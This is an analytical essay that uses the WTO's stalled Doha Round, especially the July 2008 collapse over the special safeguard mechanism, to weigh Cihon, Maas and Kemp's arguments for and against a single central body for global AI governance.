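# The WTO's Doha Round as a warning for centralised AI governance

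## What do Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue about a central body for AI?

The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened the Doha Round of trade negotiations in 2001, hoping to agree on a broad package of new rules. The talks broke down in 2008 and were never concluded. The round is a warning that a single worldwide body for governing artificial intelligence could be too slow to make rules and too hard to change once it exists.

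The reasoning behind that warning comes mainly from two 2020 papers by Cihon, Maas and Kemp. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, a conference paper, draws on the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to set out six considerations for and against a central body. *Fragmentation and the Future*, an article in the journal *Global Policy*, applies the trade-offs to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

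### How the WTO makes rules

The WTO dates from 1995, but its core rules are older. In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a deal to cut import duties. They expected a larger International Trade Organization to follow, but opposition in the US Congress ended that plan. According to the WTO's *The GATT years*, the "provisional" agreement then supplied the rules for much of world trade for 47 years. Its members made their biggest advances in rounds, which are negotiations that run for years and cover many subjects at once. The last GATT round, the Uruguay Round of 1986–94, created the WTO.

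The case for bundling subjects into one negotiation is political. A government that lets in more foreign food angers its farmers, and it can defend that concession more easily if its exporters gain in another sector. But bundling also makes negotiations larger, and the Uruguay Round at times looked too cumbersome to finish. Talks on single sectors have had mixed results. Negotiators failed to agree on maritime transport, then reached agreements in 1997 on telecommunications, information technology equipment and financial services.

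WTO members decide by consensus. Under the organisation's founding treaty, the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a decision passes if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Consensus differs from unanimity because absent or silent members do not block a decision, but any one of the 166 members can stop it by objecting. The treaty also provides for a vote when consensus fails, but members avoid using it. Robert Wolfe and Peter Ungphakorn, writing in the journal *Trade, Law and Development* (2025), count only one vote in the organisation's history, on admitting Ecuador in July 1995, which members soon came to regard as a mistake. They argue that members avoid voting because governments have to persuade parliaments and voters at home to accept whatever they agree to, and could hardly do so for an obligation that a foreign majority had imposed.

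The Doha negotiators also worked under a rule called the single undertaking, which made virtually every item in the talks part of one indivisible package. The WTO's *How the negotiations are organized* sums up the rule as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Negotiators introduced the practice in the Uruguay Round, according to the WTO's *Modalities, formulas and modes*. Because agreement also requires consensus, a member unhappy about one subject can hold up all the others.

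### What a central body would offer

Cihon and colleagues call the governance of an issue centralised when it falls under the authority of a single umbrella body. They call it fragmented when it is split among organisations that differ in scope, membership and often rules. They use "regime complex" for a network of three or more international regimes that overlap on an issue and may interfere with each other. Centralisation is a matter of degree. Trade is highly, though not entirely, centralised under the WTO, while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements.

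Cihon, Maas and Kemp weigh the costs and benefits of a central body in the abstract, without proposing a particular institution. Such a body might deal only with high-risk uses such as autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyberwarfare, or it might regulate computing hardware. The question was a practical one when they wrote, because Canada and France had proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The United States had vetoed it in the G7, and the negotiations had moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

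Cihon, Maas and Kemp's first argument for centralisation is political power, and the WTO is their main example. Its most-favoured-nation principle, which requires a member to treat all other members equally, became the foundation of international trade. The WTO has also had influence beyond trade, as negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. *The Big Chill* (Eckersley 2004), the paper they cite for this "chilling effect", supports a somewhat milder claim than the phrase suggests. It concludes that WTO agreements do limit environmental treaties, but mostly in subtle ways.

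Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other for a long time. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on how to correct this.

The other argument for a central body is that it would be more efficient and easier to take part in. Separate bodies duplicate secretariats, meetings and reporting, and the expense is hardest on poorer states and civil society groups, which cannot send people to every meeting. Separate AI bodies would also each have to pay for their own machine learning experts, who are in short supply.

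### Slowness and brittleness

However, Cihon and colleagues argue that central institutions take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Delay tends to grow with the number of participants and the stakes. In trade, they compare a 1947 tariff negotiation, which took 19 countries eight months, with the Uruguay Round, which took 125 parties 91 months. These figures come from a 2007 article by Will Martin and Patrick Messerlin on the Doha Agenda, and the article's title in the reference list is the only place the word "Doha" appears in the conference paper. Using the Doha Round as the warning therefore extends their comparison to a later round that its members never finished.

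They also give reasons why AI may be hard to govern through a central body. It tends to be difficult to build a central regime for a new technology when a few states have much larger stakes in it than the rest, or when some states or private companies know far more about it than others. Both are true of AI. The technology also keeps changing, so whoever is ahead can establish working practices before there are any rules. Small, informal groups of like-minded members may respond faster.

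Cihon, Maas and Kemp use "brittleness" to describe how an institution can fail after it is created. It may be captured by the interests it should regulate, or it may fail to adapt when the problem changes. They cite the undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic as an example of capture, and the International Labour Organization's struggle in the 1990s to reform how it admits participants and makes rules as an example of failure to adapt. The capture argument is the weaker of the two, as they partly concede, because although a single body gives lobbyists a single target, a scattered system favours actors who can afford a delegate in every forum.

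The WTO's own treaty illustrates the failure to adapt better than either of these examples. An amendment to the article on consensus takes effect only when every member has accepted it. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, reviewed members' recent reform proposals and found that all of them affirm consensus, while a growing number also suggest ways of qualifying or bypassing it. Any proposal to rewrite the rule itself would still need every member's acceptance, so a single member could block it indefinitely.

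Centralisation also makes failure more damaging. Cihon and colleagues warn that if a flagship AI institution failed publicly, it could discredit better proposals that came later, and one that survived without achieving anything could obstruct them. A fragmented system fails in the same sense only if all its parts fail at once. But this is an advantage only if one body can take over another's work, and it seems unlikely that a forum on road traffic rules, for example, could replace a failed forum on autonomous weapons.

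They do not regard brittleness as inherent in centralisation. It depends far more, in their view, on the details of an institution's design.

### Breadth against depth

Every international agreement involves a choice between breadth (how many states take part) and depth (how strict the rules are and how ambitious the commitments). Cihon and colleagues think this choice is especially awkward for a central body, because its appeal is that it would have both wide membership and real authority. They expect it would have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation".

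Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as their example of giving up depth for breadth. Negotiators expected trouble in the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. To include the United States, all the other parties accepted a weaker agreement based on "pledge and review", with few legal obligations, which a president could join without the Senate. President Obama did so (Leggett and Lattanzio, 2017, *Climate Change*), but in June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw. The country later rejoined, then formally left again in January 2026 (DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026, *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals*).

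The case is good evidence that negotiators trade depth for breadth. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a large membership, because the pressure came from one powerful state's ratification procedure. A club of ten countries that needed the United States would have faced the same obstacle in the Senate.

Global regulation of AI is difficult because the leading developers include powerful states that may be among the most averse to it. These states have resisted international rules on anti-personnel mines and cyberwarfare. Negotiators could get around this with a critical mass approach, in which a deal goes ahead once the states that matter most for the issue have joined. For military AI, they could split a comprehensive treaty into separate treaties on subjects such as testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that the major powers might ratify at least some of them.

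Cihon and colleagues offer a precedent for working outside a comprehensive agreement, but it is only partly encouraging. Some scholars hold that the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate helped climate policy because it drew commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Those commitments were non-binding, so the partnership brought in more countries without committing them to much.

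### Where the design decides

The last two considerations can count for or against a central body. Forum shopping is the practice of choosing, leaving or creating a venue to suit one's interests. Developed states used it on intellectual property, moving the subject from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also used it when they gave up on a slow UN weapons forum and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, outside it. A well-designed central body might deter forum shopping, but that would also prevent campaigners from going elsewhere, as those against landmines did.

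A single body can coordinate policy by preventing conflicting mandates. But separate bodies sometimes adjust to one another without central direction, and advocates of "polycentric" governance, meaning governance with many centres, think that such systems experiment more and learn faster. The WTO itself grew partly in this way, as GATT and various regional, bilateral and sectoral trade treaties came together in one organisation over decades. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether AI bodies will converge or conflict. They note that many AI issues are hard to govern separately because they depend on the same inputs, such as data and computing power.

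The WTO thus supports both sides of their case, probably for connected reasons. Its main agreements bind all its members, so treaty-makers in other fields try not to contradict them. But governments want a veto over any rule that will bind them, and with 166 governments wanting one, new rules come slowly. Cihon and colleagues come close to this point when they observe that the features that keep an institution stable may also prevent it from adapting.

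### Limits, remedies and recommendations

Cihon and colleagues doubt that structure is always the problem. Agendas and decision-making procedures also matter greatly, and the obstacle may be geopolitical. In that case, a new institution would only add complexity and use up scarce political attention. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had the express support of the United States, and their strength may simply have reflected American power.

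Events at the WTO support this. Its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of new members. The paper appeared at a conference two months later. Wolfe and Ungphakorn report in Trade, Law and Development that by early 2025, 130 WTO members were proposing to resume appointments and one was opposed.

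The trade-off between broad membership and strict commitments may also ease with time. Successful regimes, such as those for trade and ozone protection, have tended to add members and tighten their commitments.

Drafters can make a treaty less brittle by setting dates for renegotiation or including sunset clauses, under which provisions lapse unless the parties renew them. They can also make the treaty modular, so that members can add new parts without reopening the whole, and use principles instead of detailed rules. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a future AI institution might combine a modular structure with critical mass agreements.

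The WTO's experience indicates that founders would need to include such provisions from the start. Argentina and the United States have both proposed letting a critical mass of members bring an agreement among only some members into the WTO system. Naidu shows that this would require an amendment, which would also take effect only if every member accepted it.

In both papers, Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that the outcome will depend on the exact design of a central institution. A good one covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in an inadequate structure could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected the existing patchwork to persist for the time being, and recommend watching whether it organises itself or proves inadequate. In the conference paper, they propose monitoring whether the rules of different bodies contradict each other, whether the bodies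 take steps to work together, and whether anyone moves to fill the gaps. They suggest that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or a UN coordinating board could review the answers regularly to help decide whether to centralise further.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp predicted that AI governance would stay fragmented, and it has. But in 2026 Chatham House, a policy institute in London, concluded that none of the international bodies that governments and others had turned to, including the UN, the OECD and the G20, had made substantial progress on global AI governance.

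Maas nonetheless now leans towards a polycentric system over one large institution. According to *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026), he argues in his 2025 book that many bodies can adapt more readily to a fast-moving technology. He also considers such a system the most realistic prospect, since AI governance has to fit in among existing institutions.

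## How did the Doha Round stall, and what has been agreed since?

Trade ministers first tried to launch a new round in Seattle in 1999. Protesters disrupted the meeting, and members quarrelled over proposals to bring labour standards and several new subjects into the WTO. The way the talks were run also angered some ministers. The South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, says in *The WTO's July 2008 Mini-Ministerial* (2008) that African and Caribbean ministers were left out of the room where a selected few were negotiating, and announced that they would not join a consensus reached without them.

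Members succeeded in launching a round two years later, in Doha in November 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, some governments wanted to show unity and help a weak world economy. Members named the programme the Doha Development Agenda and promised that it would benefit poorer countries, mainly by cutting rich countries' farm subsidies and opening their markets. The deadline for finishing the talks was 1 January 2005.

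The talks broke down at Cancún in September 2003, after four days. Developing countries thought that the United States and the European Union were offering too little on agriculture. Most also opposed the rules that the EU, Japan and South Korea wanted on the "Singapore issues": investment, competition policy, government procurement and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures). Members had begun to study these four subjects at a conference in Singapore in 1996. Das, writing after Cancún, saw a repeat of the Uruguay Round, which had overrun its planned three years.

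In July 2004 members dropped the first three Singapore issues, kept trade facilitation and abandoned the deadline. In Hong Kong in December 2005 they agreed to end farm export subsidies by 2013, as part of the eventual package, and hoped to finish the round by the end of 2006. They also gave developing countries the right to a "special safeguard mechanism", which would let them raise farm tariffs when imports surged or prices fell. Members left the details of the mechanism for later.

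### Geneva, July 2008

Ministers' meetings in the summers of 2006 and 2007 failed. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, tried again in Geneva on 21 July 2008. He wanted ministers to settle the formulas for cutting tariffs and subsidies, so that governments could work out their own commitments and finish the round by the end of the year.

The most detailed account is the journalist Paul Blustein's *The Nine-Day Misadventure of the Most Favored Nations* (2008), which draws on interviews with participants and their notes. About 70 ministers came. Lamy began with a group of around 35, and on the third day moved the bargaining to seven members: the United States, the EU, Brazil, India, China, Japan and Australia. He reasoned that the wider membership could not reach a deal until these seven agreed, and promised to submit any result to all members, then 153. India asked him to add Indonesia,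 which coordinated the G33, a coalition of developing countries seeking protection for their farmers. According to the South Centre, he did not. Switzerland and African countries complained about the small group, which included no African country.

Lamy had privately put the chance of success at 15%. On Friday 25 July, he handed the seven ministers a single page of numbers. The proposal would have capped the most trade-distorting US farm subsidies at $14.5 billion a year, slightly below the latest American offer but well above actual spending of roughly $8 billion. Under the wider draft deal, rich countries would cut their farm tariffs by 50% to 73%, and developing countries by two-thirds as much. The poorest would make no cuts. Developing countries could also exempt 5% of their farm products from cuts, close to what India had asked for.

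The cuts applied to "bound" tariffs, the ceilings that a government promises not to exceed, which are often far above the tariffs it charges. Brazil, India and Indonesia had average ceilings of over 30% on industrial goods but charged between 6.7% and 12.5%. The deal would therefore have opened few markets immediately. Blustein saw its main value as insurance, since lower ceilings would leave governments less room to raise tariffs in a recession.

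Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said he could "swallow" Lamy's one-page proposal as a package, but India's commerce minister, Kamal Nath, said, "I reject everything."

After the meeting, Lamy said that members had agreed on 18 of 20 topics and failed on the 19th, the special safeguard (UN News, *Collapse of Doha round of global trade talks disappointing, says Ban*, 2008). He valued the package at more than $130 billion a year in tariff savings. Blustein disputes that a deal was very near. Powerful American farm and industry groups and leading members of Congress disliked Lamy's page, and India's opposition was stronger than earlier reports had suggested. Agreement on the 18 topics was also only provisional under the single undertaking.

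### The safeguard, worked through for one crop

The safeguard had two thresholds, and the July dispute was about the higher one. The draft let a developing country charge extra duty once a year's imports exceeded 110% of their average over the previous three years, but the new duty could not exceed the country's ceiling from before the Doha Round. Lamy's page allowed a country to go above that ceiling if imports reached 140% of the average. Baldwin (2009) reports in *The botched Doha Round negotiations on a Special Safeguard Mechanism* that the US trade representative, Susan Schwab, accepted this figure. India wanted no second threshold, so that it could raise duties as far as it thought necessary.

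Suppose a country imported 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 tonnes of lentils in three successive years, an average of 100,000, and the round lowered its tariff ceiling from 60% to 40%. The table shows the highest duty the country could charge in the fourth year under each proposal, assuming India meant that the 110% threshold alone would be enough. It also shows the 120% compromise threshold that the chair of the farm talks proposed in December 2008.

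| Imports in the fourth year | Lamy's page, July 2008 (140%) | Chair's draft, December 2008 (120%) | India's position (no second threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105,000 tonnes | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 115,000 tonnes | Up to 60% | Up to 60% | Above 60% |
| 130,000 tonnes | Up to 60% | Above 60% | Above 60% |
| 145,000 tonnes | Above 60% | Above 60% | Above 60% |

This is simplified, because the permitted increase in duty also depended on the size of the surge. But it shows that the two governments were arguing about years in which imports were between 110,000 and 140,000 tonnes.

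That range matters because ordinary import growth can reach it. Imports that rise by 5% every year are just over 110% of their average for the previous three years. To reach 140%, they would have to grow by about 19% a year. The US government feared that India's version would let countries raise tariffs above limits they had accepted in the Uruguay Round. Nath replied that he could not risk the livelihoods of hundreds of millions of people. Rich countries had also obtained a special safeguard for their own farmers in the Uruguay Round.

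Baldwin thinks the negotiators chose the wrong measure in Hong Kong. If the country in the example eats a million tonnes of lentils a year, a 10% rise in imports adds only 1% to the supply, which would do its farmers little harm. If it imports nearly all its lentils, the same rise could seriously harm the few who grow them. Baldwin checked 14 Indian farm products over four years and found that imports reached the 110% threshold in 17 of 56 cases. Consumption figures were available for eight of the 17, and in four of those the increase was less than 1% of consumption. This small sample supports the objection that a threshold based on quantity alone would often apply when farmers were in no danger. In 2001 India itself had proposed a safeguard modelled on the Uruguay Round version, which took account of consumption. The exporting countries apparently did not pursue this idea while India's position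 was still flexible.

China sided with India on the safeguard and had a separate dispute with the United States, which wanted it to join talks on deeper tariff cuts in particular industries, such as chemicals. China insisted that joining was voluntary. On Monday 28 July the US delegation attacked both countries in front of the full membership. That same day, groups representing about 100 developing countries circulated a joint statement supporting a safeguard that would be easy to use, according to *Trade*, Khor's (2008) report for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that shared their concerns.

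Lamy then tried a text with no numerical thresholds. A country could raise duties if imports were causing "demonstrable harm" to its food security and rural livelihoods, and a panel of experts could review the decision. India was willing to work from this text, although some of its allies thought the conditions too strict. The United States refused and held to the 140% threshold. Khor reports that it also wanted a fall in the product's price as a condition. On 29 July, the ninth day, Lamy told members, "This meeting has collapsed." Grammling (2008) notes in *Major setback for WTO's Doha Round* that it was the third high-level failure in three years.

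### From the December attempt to Nairobi

The financial crisis gave governments a reason to try again. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20 economies told their trade ministers to agree on the main farm and industrial questions by the end of the year. The chair of the farm talks produced the draft with the 120% threshold, which also let countries use the safeguard to raise tariffs above the old ceilings on at most 2.5% of tariff lines at any one time. Lamy consulted the main governments and announced on 12 December that he would not call the ministers back, because the governments were unwilling to make the necessary concessions.

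Negotiators still refer to that draft. *UPDATES* (2025), the farm-talks timeline on Peter Ungphakorn's Trade β Blog, calls it the closest they have come to a final agreement.

By 2015 members could not agree on whether the round still existed. The United States wanted to end it, while many developing countries wanted to keep the promises made to them in 2001. The declaration ministers adopted in Nairobi that December recorded that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandates and that others did not, because they thought new approaches were necessary. Members have never formally closed the round, and the Trade Negotiations Committee, which they set up to supervise it, still meets.

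### What members agreed in pieces

By then members had begun to negotiate single subjects separately from the package. Lamy had recommended this in May 2012, when he proposed small steps on the parts of the round that were ready. At Bali in December 2013, under his successor Roberto Azevêdo, ministers approved the Trade Facilitation Agreement, the first agreement among all members since the WTO's creation. It simplifies customs procedures and lets developing countries set their own timetable for many of its provisions. But India held up adoption of the legal text from July to November 2014, until it had firmer assurances about its public food stocks. The agreement entered into force in February 2017, once two-thirds of members had accepted it.

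At Nairobi, ministers also agreed to abolish farm export subsidies. Developed countries were to end most of them immediately and developing countries by the end of 2018, with some exceptions. Members had agreed in Hong Kong ten years earlier to end the subsidies by 2013, but that date depended on a package they never completed.

Fisheries subsidies took longer. They were on the Doha agenda in 2001, but members reached an agreement only in June 2022. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overexploited stocks and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. It came into force on 15 September 2025. The negotiators put off the harder question of subsidies that help fleets grow too large. The agreement will lapse four years after its entry into force unless members have adopted comprehensive rules or decide to keep it. Members would normally make that decision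 by consensus, so a single objection could end the agreement.

These three agreements are narrower than the 2001 plan. WTO members have still not agreed on the large cuts in farm tariffs and domestic subsidies at the centre of the 2008 package, or on the special safeguard.

### Agreements among some members

After the Buenos Aires conference of 2017 ended without major results, groups of WTO members began negotiating without the full membership. They sought plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that join. The largest is on investment facilitation, which means making a country's rules and procedures for foreign investors clearer and simpler. The agreement does not require countries to open any particular industry to foreign investors.

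By October 2026 the investment agreement had 128 participants, over three-quarters of the membership, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026). But a plurilateral agreement can join the WTO's body of treaties only by consensus, so even members that will never sign it can block it. India and South Africa opposed adding this one at the Abu Dhabi conference in 2024, and it has still not been added. India argues that members never jointly authorised the negotiations, and that such deals weaken an organisation meant to make rules for everyone. The objection has some history, since developing countries got investment and other subjects dropped from the round in 2004.

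Governments can support one plurilateral agreement without supporting the method in general. Ungphakorn points out in Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up …* (2026) that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group has said nothing positive about such agreements in the reform talks, although two-thirds of its members belong to the investment deal.

Participants in another agreement, on electronic commerce, have deposited its text with the current director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala. At a meeting on 5–6 October 2026, the United States criticised her for accepting it, and the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

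### Yaoundé and the talks in autumn 2026

Members had little hope of a farm deal at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 26–30 March 2026. The chair of the farm talks, Ali Sarfraz Hussain of Pakistan, had prepared a short declaration calling for negotiations to continue, but delegations could not agree to send even that to ministers. The ministers then failed to agree on a work plan. It was the third conference in a row to end with nothing on agriculture, according to the Trade β Blog timeline.

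Okonjo-Iweala said at the close that the WTO had found a new, more nimble way of working. Six months later she called the pace of negotiations "relatively modest". Trade β Blog considers that an understatement, because no official WTO negotiation had made real progress for at least two years. On 30 November she told members that no area had yet returned to substantive negotiation, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). She wants them to use 2027 to regain momentum before the next conference, in 2028.

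Talks on reforming the WTO now run in four groups. One deals with decision-making, including the consensus rule and plurilateral agreements. The other three cover the treatment of developing countries, unfair competition through subsidies and other means, and basic principles such as non-discrimination. The WTO (2026) described a meeting on 23 October as evidence of a "clear shift" to more substantive discussion. But in Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), Ungphakorn observes that the claims of progress seem to rest mainly on the number of papers and comments from members, who after several years are still debating how to discuss reform. He thinks they are keeping the discussion going until politics allows them to make progress.

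The fisheries talks look somewhat better. Their chair, Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, believes members are more prepared for the next stage than they were at the start of 2026, and hopes they will start negotiating on a text in early 2027. Subsidies for distant-water fleets could then become a major issue, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026).

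Agriculture negotiators have been receiving briefings on the history of their talks. On 23 November, WTO staff briefed them on the special safeguard mechanism, according to the WTO's *Members briefed on food export restrictions history, safeguard mechanism* (2026). Many delegations called the mechanism vital for farmers in developing countries and wanted to negotiate it separately. Some exporting countries repeated that they could not discuss it apart from wider cuts in farm tariffs. Hussain plans another session on the mechanism for 25 January 2027.

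## Did the round stall because so many countries had to agree?

The Doha Round supports the warning about a central AI body only if the size of the WTO's membership helped cause the failure. Size probably slowed the talks, but the evidence that it made them fail is weaker, because the July 2008 bargaining collapsed among seven members before the rest had a final text to accept or reject.

### The pace of earlier rounds

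Cihon and colleagues contrast the 1947 negotiation, which cut tariffs by about 3.3 percentage points a month, with the Uruguay Round, which cut them by about 0.4. By July 2008 the Doha negotiators had worked for 80 months without cutting any tariffs.

The figures for the rounds in between come from Martin and Messerlin's table of all the GATT rounds, which also appears in VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*. The last column below shows each cut divided by the length of its round.

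| Round (start) | Members | Months | Average tariff cut | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva (1947) | 19 | 8 | 26% | 3.3 |
| Annecy (1949) | 20 | 8 | 3% | 0.4 |
| Torquay (1950) | 33 | 8 | 4% | 0.5 |
| Geneva (1955) | 35 | 16 | 3% | 0.2 |
| Dillon (1960) | 40 | 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
| Kennedy (1963) | 74 | 42 | 37% | 0.9 |
| Tokyo (1974) | 84 | 74 | 33% | 0.4 |
| Uruguay (1986) | 125 | 91 | 38% | 0.4 |
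| Doha (2001), to July 2008 | 153 | 80 | None | 0 |

Rounds with more countries generally took longer. But apart from the 1947 round, the completed rounds show no sign that larger ones cut tariffs more slowly. The 20 countries at Annecy and the 125 in the Uruguay Round cut tariffs at about the same pace, and the 74 in the Kennedy Round cut them twice as fast.

This does not rule out the number of members as a cause either, because the table leaves out too much. The figures for the first five rounds cover only US tariff cuts, and the later ones cover only cuts to rich countries' tariffs on industrial goods. The Uruguay negotiators also wrote rules on services, patents and farm trade, which took time but do not count as tariff cuts. The rounds also had different purposes. According to *The World Trade Organization and the Future of Multilateralism* (Baldwin, 2015), most of the early ones dealt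 mainly with rules and with new members such as Germany and Japan.

The 1947 negotiators also had unusual advantages. Tariffs were still high after the trade wars of the 1930s, so there was plenty to cut. The start of the Cold War also gave Western governments a strategic reason to trade with each other. VoxEU's *Reviving WTO Doha's woes and structural challenges* suggests that the end of the Cold War may have weakened those governments' will to reach worldwide deals.

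Martin and Messerlin (2007), in *Why is it so difficult?*, judge that the WTO has coped "reasonably well" with its growing membership and even with its "mediaeval" decision-making. They point instead to three other difficulties: rich countries had few industrial tariffs left to cut, concerns other than trade were growing in importance, and adjustment to a world with several centres of power was slow. The article behind the comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that the number of members was the main problem.

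### A veto for every member

Baldwin makes the best case for blaming the number of countries, and it depends on a change in the rules. Under GATT, rich countries lowered their tariffs in exchange for lower tariffs abroad, so their exporters had a reason to lobby against protection at home. Each round weakened firms that competed with imports and strengthened exporters, which made the next round easier. Baldwin calls this a "juggernaut". His evidence is that farm tariffs and developing countries' tariffs, which were not part of the exchange, stayed high for decades. He concedes that economists have not tested the idea statistically, because the historical tariff data are too poor.

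Consensus was workable under GATT because most members had little reason to object. Developing countries did not have to cut their own tariffs and could ignore most rules they disliked, but their exporters still benefited from other countries' cuts. In the Tokyo Round, members wrote some new rules as codes that bound only the countries that signed them. A government that lost a trade dispute could also block the ruling.

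The Uruguay Round bound every member to its results as a single package, and a government that lost a dispute could no longer block the ruling. Baldwin counts four members with an effective veto before these changes (the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada) and more than a hundred after them.

Most of the developing countries had small markets and therefore little to bargain with, but consensus let them block a deal. They formed more new coalitions to protect their own markets than to open foreign ones. In theory, extra members need not make a deal harder, provided they bring markets that others want to enter.

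If Baldwin is right, the difficulty of reaching a deal depends on how many governments it binds, and an organisation can reduce that number without expelling anyone. GATT did so by exempting most of its members. The Doha drafts would have done so to a lesser extent, by exempting the poorest countries from tariff cuts.

The effect of these hundred vetoes is harder to see in July 2008. Smaller countries had some indirect influence, because India had a large coalition behind it and the full membership had promised in Hong Kong to create the special safeguard. A smaller WTO might have made fewer such promises, but India would still have had its own farmers to protect.

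Stephen and Parízek (2018), in *New Powers and the Distribution of Preferences in Global Trade Governance*, doubt that the rules were the main cause, because the Uruguay Round had largely the same ones and ended in agreement. But the two rounds were less alike than that. Baldwin says that the outlines of the all-or-nothing package emerged only in December 1991, five years into the Uruguay talks, and that the outcome surprised many developing countries. In the Doha Round, they knew from the beginning that they would be bound by whatever they did not block.

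The later agreements offer a better test. The WTO had more members in 2013 and 2022 than in 2008, yet they reached consensus on trade facilitation and then on fisheries subsidies by taking each subject out of the package. Both subjects were easier than farm tariffs, so the comparison is not decisive, but it suggests that bundling did more damage than the number of members. Specialists disagree about bundling. *The Doha Round Impasse* (Evenett 2013) reports that the economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott call the single undertaking the round's "fatal flaw", while Robert Wolfe thinks it is inherent in the way WTO members negotiate.

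### New powers with different aims

Stephen and Parízek think the round failed because the countries whose agreement mattered most had come to want different things. Between the 1990s and 2010–17, the share of world output produced by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa rose from about 8% to 21%. The share of the G7, the group of large rich economies, fell from 66% to 47%.

Stephen and Parízek coded trade ministers' speeches at eight WTO conferences between 1996 and 2011 to find out what governments wanted. Their scale ran from 0, for no new rules, to 4, for complete liberalisation. The G7 countries averaged 2.8, and Brazil, India, China and South Africa averaged 2.0. The overall gap was modest, but the G7 pressed harder to open markets in industrial goods and services, while the other four pressed harder on agriculture. The two groups were furthest apart on investment and the other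 Singapore issues.

This is good evidence of disagreement, but it does not fully explain the failure. Members had dropped all but one of the Singapore issues four years before the 2008 meeting. Opposite interests in farming and industry can also make a deal possible, since each side has something the other wants. Stephen and Parízek cannot show directly that disagreement had grown, because they averaged each country's position over the whole period and had no matching scores for the Uruguay Round. They infer it from the arrival of countries with different economic policies at the centre of the talks.

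In UNU-WIDER's *Rising powers and the collapse of the Doha Round*, the political economist Kristen Hopewell argues that most states were broadly satisfied with the 2008 draft, but the United States balked because of China. Chinese exports had surged since the country joined the WTO in 2001, yet the draft would have given China the lenient terms meant for developing countries. The United States demanded more, and China replied that it had already made major concessions to join. Blustein's account of the meeting shows that this understates India's opposition, but in both accounts the disagreement was between a few large economies.

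A smaller membership would have helped here only if it had excluded China or India. India and Brazil had belonged to GATT since the 1940s, so the growth in membership did not bring them in, but their economic weight had changed. Baldwin writes that the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada bought two-thirds of the world's imports in the GATT period, but only about half by 2015. Those four might have reached a deal more easily among themselves, but it would have left out the growing markets that their exporters wanted to enter.

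### A deal that few people needed

The round also lost support because tariffs were falling without it. Baldwin reports that the average tariff charged worldwide fell from 10% to 7% between 2001 and 2012, and in South Asia from 22% to 13%. Developing countries were competing to host stages of production that rich-country firms were moving abroad, and high tariffs deterred these firms because such factories import many of their parts. Exporters in rich countries gained easier access to these markets without giving anything in return, so they had less reason to lobby for Doha.

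Firms with production spread over several countries cared more about protecting their investments and know-how. Dozens of WTO members refused to widen the Doha agenda to include these subjects, so governments increasingly dealt with them in regional agreements and investment treaties. A smaller organisation might well have done better on these subjects.

The expected gains were small for some of the countries that had to agree. VoxEU's *Doha's near death experience at Potsdam* compares two estimates of the gains with economic growth in 2000–2005. The estimated gains equalled 18 to 24 days of growth for India and 37 to 82 days for Brazil. For China, one estimate was a gain of three days' growth and the other was a loss.

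Evenett uses a simple model to show how such pressures can make a negotiation fail even between two parties, an industrialised North and a developing South. Each side's legislature will ratify a deal only if the other side cuts its tariffs enough. The parties have also agreed that the South should cut less, which Evenett interprets as requiring the North to cut at least twice as much. They negotiate over tariff ceilings, but exporters care about the tariffs they actually pay.

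Suppose the North's exporters need a cut of 3 percentage points in the South's actual tariffs, and the South's ceilings are 5 points above those tariffs. The South must then lower its ceilings by 8 points, and the two-for-one rule requires the North to cut by at least 16. But according to Baldwin, rich countries' average ceilings were already below 3%, so no deal can meet all the conditions. The real Doha formulas used percentage cuts and were more flexible, but the example shows why the South's voluntary tariff cuts could make a deal harder. Each cut widened the gap between the South's ceilings and its actual tariffs, so the North had to ask for larger ceiling cuts.

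Domestic politics made ratification harder. Evenett notes that sceptics of trade replaced several of its supporters in the US Congress in the 2006 elections, and that the US government lost the "fast track" authority that had eased approval of trade deals. EU exports were already growing by an average of 12% a year from 2001 to 2007, after shrinking by 2% a year during the Uruguay Round, so politicians had little reason to fight farmers and manufacturers at home for slightly faster growth.

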